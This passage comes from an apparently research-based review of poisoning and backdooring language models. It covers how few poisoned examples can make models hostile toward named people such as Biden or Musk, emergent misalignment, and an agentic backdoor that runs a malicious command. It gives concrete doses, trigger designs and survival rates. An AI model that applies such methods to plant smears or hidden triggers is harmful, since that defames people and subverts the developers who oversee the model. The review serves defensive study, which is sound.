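*ToxScreen* is the hardest case to reconcile with the prediction. Hughes and colleagues chose Elon Musk as their target, and any modern pretraining set must contain an enormous amount about him. Even so, the strongest attack on each of the six models turned more than half of the answers about him negative. But their clean examples for this attack were deliberately about other subjects, so the target share in that stage of training must have been close to 100%. Fame from pretraining seems to protect a person only weakly when the later stage contains no other examples about them. The experiment had no obscure target for comparison, so Musk's fame may have helped him somewhat. It also measured negative tone, and a group's resistance to hate speech could depend on other factors, such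 as how firmly the developer has trained the model to refuse it.

### From examples to a concept

An entity trigger works only if the model generalises from the poisoned examples to the person they are about. The dot product suggests that this happens when the examples share a subject but differ in wording, because over many steps the effects specific to each wording partly cancel out, while those tied to the subject add up.

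Hughes and colleagues tested this with a trigger made of several descriptions of Joe Biden. The words "Joe Biden" never appeared in the training data, but they triggered the planted behaviour afterwards, so the model had learned something more general than the phrases. The trigger also extended to other politicians, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to target only Biden. When the researchers tested a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, with the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, the planted behaviour appeared in up to 97% of tests.

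The planted behaviour in that test appears to have been compliance with harmful requests, so the result isn't direct evidence about hostility. The politicians' names may also have triggered compliance partly because almost any input did. When the researchers tried thousands of random tokens on a Llama-3.1-8B model poisoned to stop refusing, the median token got it to comply 53% of the time. But Hughes and colleagues also measured how strongly the input was connected to the parameters that control refusal. The politicians' names cut that connection to roughly a fifth of its usual strength, while most of the random strings that got high rates of compliance in such tests left it above 80%. It is therefore more likely that the trigger's effect spread from Biden to other American politicians.

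One would expect such a leak from the loss. If the training data contains poisoned examples about Biden and no clean examples about Trump, then "respond this way to Biden" and "respond this way to American presidents" fit the data equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the narrower rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found the opposite with exact-phrase triggers. Similar-looking phrases mostly failed to set off the planted behaviour, which was a switch of language in one experiment and compliance with harmful requests in another. A model has more to generalise from when the trigger is a person than when it is a fixed phrase, because a person belongs to many categories at once.

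Sun, Aksitov and colleagues studied the same kind of leak with harmless facts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They inserted 1,320 unusual texts into the training of several models, one text at a time. After one model learned from a text that vermilion is the colour of joy, it began to give vermilion as the colour of sand and polluted water. The leak was much weaker for questions about a different theme, such as jobs or countries. In one set of tests, showing a model the text three times was enough for the pattern to appear.

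The less probable a text's key word was before training, the more the word leaked. Words the model had given a probability above about 0.1% barely leaked. This suggests that an outrageous claim about Varnhoek would contaminate answers about other journalists more than a mildly unflattering one, although Sun and colleagues tested neither people nor hostility.

The gap in Ren's formula could explain Sun and colleagues' result, since a surprising word produces a bigger update. The data only partly support this explanation, and Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us". In Google's PaLM 2, texts that the model memorised more strongly also leaked more, but Llama and Gemma did not show this link. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes also cut the leak in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, while the model still largely learned the text. A model therefore seems able, to some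 extent, to learn a claim without spreading it.

It is less clear how far hostility towards one named person spreads to similar people. In *ToxScreen*, the models poisoned against Musk scored between 0% and 3% on control questions that didn't mention him, but the judging model counted only negativity towards Musk. A sneering answer about another billionaire would not have counted, so the low scores don't rule out hostility spreading to people like him.

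### When narrow data changes the whole character

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread well beyond similar people. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as teaching material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore generalised more from the apparent intention behind the code than from the code itself.

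Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got the same effect from incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. That category could include some hate speech, but they didn't measure hatred of any group separately.

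A general change of character would break the two-case rule, so it is no use to someone who wants a model to be hostile only to Varnhoek. It also seems to take far more bad data. In mixtures of good and bad examples, Wang and colleagues first saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was bad. Fifty-two examples in 52,000 is only 0.1%. The result still matters here because training data with no hostile sentences can make a model hostile, and checking a dataset only for abusive language would miss such data.

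### Where the hostility sits inside a model

A model processing text produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for directions among them that correspond to recognisable ideas. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to look for features that had become more active after training on bad data. Of the 2.1 million features, ten had the strongest control over misalignment.

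The most powerful feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, so the feature at least partly controls the behaviour. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews of things such as films and restaurants.

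Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss, and the model also picks up their other habits.

Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, support part of this account. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Even before any harmful training, the differences in activations fell along similar directions in four unrelated subject areas. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misalignment in up to 45.4%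 of answers.

However, the blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice. It may have lost the ability to learn any bad character, which would make it less surprising that misalignment didn't spread. Nadaf acknowledges this problem, and the preprint covers only this one model. The experiment also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

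*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that a model suppresses insecure code and toxic language through a shared internal direction, so training that weakens the suppression of one weakens the other. That could explain some cases, but it doesn't easily explain another result from Wang and colleagues, in which a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became just as misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. These explanations could all be partly true.

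Applying these findings to poisoning against a named target is still conjecture. Perhaps a question about Varnhoek activates something like the toxic persona in a poisoned model, and a question about bread doesn't. That would fit the two-case rule, but none of these experiments looked for the feature in a model with an entity trigger. GPT-4o has separate features for toxic speech and scathing reviews, so hate speech and a negative tone may also depend on different features. If they do, researchers who study a model poisoned to disparage a politician may learn little about the internal workings of one poisoned to demean a religion.

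Another reason for caution is that Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction for a planted behaviour often doesn't match the direction for the same behaviour in its ordinary form. They also deleted parts of poisoned models to locate the backdoors, and concluded that the ability to suppress refusals is concentrated in a few places, while a triggered negative tone is spread through the model as widely as general knowledge.

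The contrast looks weaker in their results. After they removed half of certain components, both kinds of model kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The success rate of the refusal backdoor fell by half to two thirds, and that of the negative tone by a little over two fifths. When they removed 90%, the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, but the models then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. Such models may produce barely coherent text, so a "negative" label from the judge isn't necessarily evidence of the backdoor.

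## How much poison does pretraining take, and does it survive later training?

An outsider's poisoned web page is one of billions in the pretraining data. For the attack to work, what the model learns from that page has to survive instruction tuning and preference training, which usually use data the outsider can't change.

Researchers used to state the amount of poison needed as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the required percentage is fixed, an attacker needs ten times as much poison when a developer trains on ten times as much text, so the largest models should be the safest.

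### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the amount of clean text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times.

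The planted behaviour was gibberish. A poisoned model was supposed to write normally until a rare trigger string appeared, and then produce nonsense. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which comes from the loss *L* described in the previous section, averaged over the *n* tokens of a text:

$$
\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)
$$

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

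The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about the same. The backdoor also tended to appear after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had seen in between.

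If the number of poisoned documents needed stays at 250 as the training set grows, developers can't rely on clean text to dilute the poison, and the attacker has more places to put those documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example. The trigger's rarity, discussed in the previous section, probably helps the attack too.

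The team then checked whether the result depended on the set-up. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, from the halfway point with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting the poisoning early, midway or near the end of pretraining made little difference. When each batch of training data contained more poisoned examples, the model needed slightly more of them in total. A model updates its parameters after each batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

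The figure of 250 does not hold in every setting. In the Pythia runs that used fully poisoned batches, a strong effect took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,000 examples, although packing them that closely is inefficient. The largest training set in the main experiment was also small by commercial standards, at about a fortieth of the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that NIST cites. Gibberish is also easy to learn, whereas a model trained to disparage Ilse Varnhoek must recognise questions about her in any wording and produce fluent criticism that fits each one. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and their experiments did not measure attitudes to any person or group.

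### Planting a belief

Zhang and colleagues (not the team that traced Poison Fountain) had already tried to instill something closer to an attitude. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them clean instruction tuning and preference training. One of their attacks, which they called belief manipulation, used no trigger string. Like an entity trigger, it would affect anyone who asked about the subject.

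The poisoned examples were short dialogues that compared two things. For 50 pairs of competing products or companies, the answer always favoured one of the pair, which the researchers had picked at random. For another 50 pairs, the question was factual, such as which of two rivers is longer, and the answer was always wrong. The researchers then tested each comparison with questions the model hadn't seen. They gave the model two prepared answers and counted the attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer.

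After both stages of later training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than clean control models did, on both factual and commercial questions. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California. So a planted falsehood can outlast ordinary later training, which matters for defamation. But the test didn't use claims about private individuals or measure hostile tone.

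Zhang and colleagues set a low threshold for persistence, counting any measurable difference from the clean control model. Comparing probabilities also reveals small shifts that a user might never notice in a written answer. But the models saw little poison for each belief. If the 0.1% was spread evenly over all 100 comparisons, each one got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. Each comparison had only 40 training questions, so the models presumably saw the same few dialogues hundreds of times.

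Two of the other attacks also survived later training. One made the model produce gibberish, as the attack in later work by Souly and colleagues did, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The other made the model repeat its own prompt.

The attack that failed is the one most relevant to hate speech. It trained models on harmful requests that contained a trigger and received compliant answers, so that they would stop refusing whenever the trigger appeared. After ordinary safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. When the researchers asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model for a speech against an ethnic group, it produced incoherent text. The poison had clearly had some effect, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complex pattern. A more capable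 model might learn it, so the failure is only weak reassurance.

This fits the account of training in the previous section. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly counter a backdoor that makes the model comply. It includes very few comparisons of printer brands, so a planted preference for one brand may survive. By the same logic, a mildly unfair opinion of Varnhoek might survive safety training more easily than open abuse of her religion, but nobody has compared the two in pretraining.

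### What instruction tuning leaves behind

Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed in short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. They trained separate models for each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They then instruction-tuned every model on clean chat and safety data.

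The score is the percentage of unseen questions on which the model gave the answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter control model scored 52.5%, and poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the poisoned model scored only 2.6 percentage points above its control.

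The same thing happened at every size, although the smaller models kept more of the effect:

| Parameters | Rise over the control before tuning (points) | Rise after tuning (points) | Portion that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

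The largest model kept more of the preference than the second largest, but with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, this difference may be due to chance. The overall pattern still suggests that the larger models learned the preference as well as the smaller ones and then lost more of it.

It is unclear why they lost the preference. The tuning data presumably contained little about Boeing or Renault, so it can't have corrected the preference the way safety training corrects compliance. The test may be part of the reason, because Graf and colleagues questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the poison and the tuned models in a standard chat format. A model that had learned to praise Boeing only in dialogues laid out like the poison would show a strong preference in the first test and a weak one in the second, even if instruction tuning had erased nothing. Larger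 models may be better at keeping such a pattern tied to its format, but that is a guess. Poison without labels marking the question and the answer shows a similar drop. In the largest model, its effect fell from 18.2 points before tuning to slightly below zero afterwards.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this picture most directly, though it studies a different harm, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a malicious command on its user's computer. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models longer clean training than either of the earlier studies had, through instruction tuning, preference training, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the models were rewarded for correct results on computer tasks.

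The backdoor survived every later stage of training and was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the final attack success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. In the largest model, each later stage changed the rate by less than two percentage points. The rates were much lower with a rare trigger string, but they also rose with model size. The clean control models never produced the command.

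Those percentages flatter the attack in one respect. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them contained the command. That makes sense for an attacker who needs only one lucky break, but somebody who asks about Varnhoek usually asks once. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could correspond to as little as 8% for a single attempt:

$$
1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93
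$$

(The true single-attempt average is probably higher, since some requests will have set off the backdoor far more readily than others.)

Even so, the two trends run in opposite directions. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference, since both teams poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, but the kind of poison might. Hu and colleagues compared sample dialogues that demonstrated the behaviour with ordinary documents that described it as a fact. In the largest model, with the naturally occurring trigger, the final success rate was 3.2% for the dialogues and 92.7% for the documents. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves intact what the model has learned as knowledge. Graf and colleagues used only questions and answers, so their result of 2.6 points may understate the effect of articles making the same claims.

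This is a reason to doubt that instruction tuning will remove smears learned from the web, since most smears are written as claims. But the planted command was a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues caution that they don't know whether behaviours that go beyond a memorised string would last as well. Hostility towards a person is such a behaviour, because the words have to change with every question.

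Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through realistic later training, so their experiments don't settle whether the poison survives it. (Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite them as showing that such backdoors do.) Souly and colleagues did find that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. Training directly against the switch, with German questions answered in English, nearly removed it from Pythia, but a developer can't do this without knowing what the poison does.

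### Does the number matter, or the share?

Souly and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the results. With *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples, it is

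$$
\text{attack success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same points, according to the paper, but any curve through them would have to be nearly as flat.

For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data, which taught the model nothing about harmful requests. As the datasets grew, only this harmless data increased relative to the poison, so poison still made up half of the examples relevant to harmful requests.

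*Phantom Transfer* reports the opposite result for a different kind of poison. The researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary questions whose answers slightly favoured Catholicism without mentioning it, then asked the model to name its favourites. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without raising their share did not make the attack more effective.

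The two findings are compatible if clean data protects a model only when it contains different responses to similar prompts, as the target share in the previous section suggests. Recipes and essays don't counteract a rare trigger because they don't contain it, but every unslanted answer in the dataset helps counteract a faint slant spread over thousands of everyday answers.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help the attacker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list mentioned a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72%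 of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else. In datasets of 30,000 examples with varying shares of poison, the effect was strongest at 30% and absent at 0% and 100%.

They attribute this to contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them the odd behaviour belongs to. It tends to connect the behaviour with the task of listing numbers, where nobody will notice it. Clean lists for other users let the model rule out the task and connect the behaviour with the name instead.

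The number of poisoned examples still matters. A related experiment used old-fashioned bird names to teach a model a nineteenth-century manner. Cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100, with the total amount of data unchanged, reduced the rate of that behaviour from 77.3% to 7.7%. None of the behaviours in these experiments was hostility towards the person named. But if contrast with clean examples works the same way when the trigger is a person's name, clean profiles of other journalists could teach a model to show contempt only for Varnhoek, while clean profiles of Varnhoek herself would protect her.

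The experiments on company preferences allow a better test for targets that people really write about. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so a fixed poisoning rate gave those models more poison. Their results therefore include runs with nearly the same number of poisoned tokens at very different rates. These are the rises before instruction tuning, with the token counts worked out from the 40 tokens per parameter:

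| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| about 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| about 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

A tenfold difference in the poisoning rate hardly changed the effect, but a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned tokens nearly doubled it. This suggests that the number matters more than the rate. It also casts doubt on the idea that fame protects a target, because the larger training sets must have contained far more clean text about Boeing and Pfizer. Perhaps that text did little to counter the poison because it rarely compared the companies directly. The larger model may also have learned more from each example, which would hide any weakening of the poison by clean text. A fair test would keep the model the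 same size and vary only the amount of clean text about the target.

After instruction tuning, the amount of poison no longer made much difference by either measure. The 1.3-billion-parameter models pretrained at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% ended up 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points above the clean control model, so an attacker using this kind of poison would have gained almost nothing by poisoning a hundred times as much data.

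## How many fine-tuning examples turn a model against a named person?

Clean instruction tuning removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining. An attacker who can add examples to the fine-tuning data may avoid this problem, because little or no clean training follows. The attacker can also show the model exactly the behaviour they want, because fine-tuning examples pair questions with answers.

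### From misread reviews to hostile answers

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned examples could change how a model treated a chosen phrase, even in tasks that the poison didn't cover. They trained models to label texts such as reviews and online comments as positive or negative. The models went through about 5,000 training examples ten times, and roughly 2% of those examples were poisoned.

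Almost all of the experiments trained models to label negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond, although according to the abstract the poison gave phrases a "consistent negative polarity". A model with 3 billion parameters mislabeled these texts 92.8% of the time. In the one experiment where Bond's name made texts look negative instead, the error rate was 81%.

None of these models wrote anything hostile, but nine of the 13 test tasks involved detecting hate speech, identity attacks and similar abuse. If a website used such a model as a moderation filter, abuse of the person named in the trigger would get through.

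Eric Wallace, one of Wan's co-authors, had already come closer to hostile text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). He and his colleagues fine-tuned a language model on poisoned dialogue so that it produced negative sentences when the input contained the phrase "Apple iPhone". In 2023, Yan and colleagues went further by poisoning a general-purpose assistant and targeting a living politician instead of a phone.

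### What 52 examples did to Alpaca

They replaced 52 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 training examples with questions about Joe Biden and slanted answers. The share of negative answers to 200 new questions about him rose from 0% to 40%. Half as much poison also had a clear effect, while ten times as much added little:

| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
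| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

One reason for the plateau, as Yan and colleagues point out, is that some test questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a hostile answer. The way they made the poisoned examples probably matters too. They had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write the answers, with an instruction to be subtly negative where appropriate. When they gave it the same instruction with the test questions, only 44% of its answers were negative, so Alpaca, which was trained to imitate it, was unlikely to become more hostile than that.

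The same pattern appears for the other two targets. These are the shares of negative answers at a poisoning rate of 1%, with several comparisons:

| Model | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Alpaca with extra unslanted examples about the target | 0.5% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Clean Alpaca, with an open instruction to be negative | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca with poison whose questions weren't about the target | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
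| Poisoned Alpaca | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| text-davinci-003, with an open instruction to be negative | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

The extra unslanted examples show that Alpaca did not become more critical simply because it was trained on more text about Biden. More surprisingly, poisoning made Alpaca far more negative about him than openly instructing it to be negative did, presumably because a model this small follows such instructions poorly and learns better from examples.

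The poisoning mostly affected answers about its target. In the model poisoned against Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The largest side effect was in the model poisoned against OpenAI, where the share of negative answers about DeepMind, a competitor, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

The poisoned answers were also of lower quality. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, graded them from 1 to 10 without access to the hidden instruction. The average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion, while the grades for general questions hardly changed. The grades for text-davinci-003 fell about as much when it followed the open instruction about Biden, so the bias itself probably caused the drop, rather than damage to the model. The researchers' method for filtering poisoned data relies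 on this loss of quality. The bias may be harder for people to detect than it was for GPT-4. Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves and found the slant difficult to identify without consulting other sources.

### Six models and Elon Musk

Three years later, Hughes and colleagues tried a similar attack on newer models. They had Claude write 592 poisoned examples, each pairing a question about Elon Musk with a negative answer, and 500 neutral examples about other subjects. They then added 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

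The 592 examples were a pool to draw from, so the figure isn't the number needed to poison a model. The researchers prepared training sets with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and most models had 10%. In a set that kept all 1,000 clean examples, a rate of 10% would mean about 111 poisoned ones:

$$
\frac{111}{1{,}000+111}\approx 10\%
$$

That rate is a hundred times the rate in the 52-example attack on Biden, but the number of poisoned examples is only about twice as large. Some of the training sets drew on smaller pools and would have contained fewer poisoned examples.

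| Model | Parameters | Negative answers about Musk | Score on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 63% | 0% |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | 92% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 0% |

Each figure is for the strongest attack on that model, so a typical attack would score lower. The test used only 60 questions about Musk, so the 63% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The scores on other subjects count only hostility towards Musk.

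The results table doesn't show how often clean control models criticise Musk when asked the same questions. Hughes and colleagues generated their questions in eight categories, one of them adversarial, and any model might answer some of those critically. The background rate may have been low, since clean Alpaca was negative in 1% of its answers about Musk in the 2023 experiment, but the model, the questions and Musk's public reputation were all different then.

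The entity trigger was more dependable than the older kind of trigger, a fixed word or phrase. With a fixed word or phrase, the strongest attack made four of the six models strongly negative in 71% to 85% of answers, but only 5% for OLMo-3 and 8% for the largest Llama. When the trigger was Musk, those two models were strongly negative in 92% and 100% of answers. Both attacks concern negative tone, and neither was used to test whether a model would insult Musk or accuse him of invented crimes.

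### What makes a planted association stick

The most systematic study of why such attacks succeed or fail is *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which trained 12 open models to work a particular harmless word into their poems and stories. (This is a different team from the one that taught models that vermilion is the colour of joy.) The word was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, and the trigger was the writing task itself. The study therefore didn't test changes in tone or the planting of falsehoods, but the researchers could vary one condition at a time over hundreds of training runs.

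Most runs used ten poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. On average, 38.8% of the poems then contained the planted content. The rate passed 70% for 11 of the 12 models in their most favourable settings. The planted words appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on other tasks, averaged over all runs.

The success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7% when each poisoned poem mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once. It fell with length, from 33.7% for pieces of 100 words to 11.4% for pieces of 1,000. The attack was also less successful when the user's request specified more of the content, averaging 39% for poems written from a title but 12% for stories that had to include a list of facts. By analogy, a poisoned model might be more likely to express hostility when answering an open question about Ilse Varnhoek than when summarizing a long article about her, though nobody has tested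 this.

Models learned some categories much more easily than others. Those that saw seven different years in the poison later used about 39, so they had learned to mention a year rather than to repeat those seven. With famous people, they mostly repeated two or three names from the poison. The poisoning succeeded in 50.4% of poems when the target was a single fixed name, but in only 12.7% when any name from a list counted. Ten examples may be enough to tie a behaviour to one person but not to a loose collection of people.

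The training method made the biggest difference. Most of the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In a direct comparison, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. Sun and colleagues think full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading the changes over the whole model.

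LoRA does not always make a model more susceptible to poisoning than full fine-tuning does. Yan and colleagues found that 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative after full fine-tuning, compared with 33% after LoRA. The difference in *PoisonForge* more likely came from the learning rate, which was ten times higher in the LoRA runs. With only about 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning at a low rate may have ended before the model had learned much from the ten poisoned ones. The number of passes through the data matters for the same reason. With the same 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues measured an error rate of 21.4% after two passes and 92.8% after ten.

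*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) extends the *PoisonForge* attack from planting single words to planting a complete sentence. This brings the attack closer to defamation because a sentence, unlike a lone name, can make a false claim about somebody.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues thought larger models were easier to poison, because their attack on sentiment labels worked far better on the two larger models than on the smallest. But when they tried to make the models fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model's scores fell the least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

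In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) objected that results from three sizes of one model, with no error bars, couldn't settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families. In the experiment most relevant here, they mixed answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News personality into passages from books, then scored how biased the models' answers became.

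| Study | Planted behaviour | Parameters | Poisoned examples | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Misjudging the sentiment of texts | 0.77 to 11 billion | 100 (about 2%) | About 40% success in the smallest model, nearly 100% in the others |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answers about Biden | 7 to 65 billion | 520 (1%) | Rise from 33% to 40.5% |
| Bowen and colleagues | Negative answers about Biden | 1.5 to 72 billion | 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) | Modest rise on average, reversed in one family |
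| Hughes and colleagues | Negative answers about Musk | 1 to 70 billion | Mostly 10% | No clear pattern |
| Sun and colleagues | Using a planted word | 2 to 32 billion | 10 (1%) | No significant effect |

The studies that found no pattern compared models from different families, which differ in their pretraining data and safety training. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest and weakest results came from Llama and Gemma, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to size. The 70-billion-parameter model was also fine-tuned only with LoRA, while some smaller models had full fine-tuning.

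Within model families, the *PoisonForge* results look much more like those of Bowen and colleagues. From the smallest model to the largest, the average success rate rose from 30.1% to 47.6% in Qwen-2 and from 33.7% to 46.5% in Qwen-3. It barely changed between the two Llama models and fell slightly in Gemma-2, from 38.4% to 35.8%. The fall is small enough to be chance, but Bowen and colleagues also found the reverse trend in Gemma-2. They suspect that its smallest model may be unusually easy to poison, rather than its largest being unusually hard to poison.

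Larger models seem somewhat easier to poison through fine-tuning, probably because they learn more from each example. The effect is modest for hostility towards a person. In the Biden experiment with LoRA, a model nine times as large gave negative answers 7.5 percentage points more often. Developers shouldn't expect size to protect a model, and model family and training method can affect its vulnerability more than size does.

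Commercial models of the period were vulnerable too. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5, which then gave negative answers to 29% of questions about Biden, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. Bowen and colleagues poisoned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which then scored near the top of the researchers' bias scale. OpenAI's moderation system blocked one smaller model after training but let those two through. Nobody has published the same test on the leading models of 2026.

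### Who judges, and what they ask

Every percentage for hostile answers depends on which answers a language model classified as negative. Yan's team used ChatGPT. The main text of *ToxScreen* names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge for the Musk attack, but its appendix names Claude Haiku 4.5 and attributes the headline rates to it. Hughes and colleagues argue that the two judges measure the same thing, but one could still be more likely than the other to classify, for example, a plain list of Musk's missed deadlines as negative. If the appendix is right, a Claude model also graded attacks that used poisoned examples written by another Claude model.

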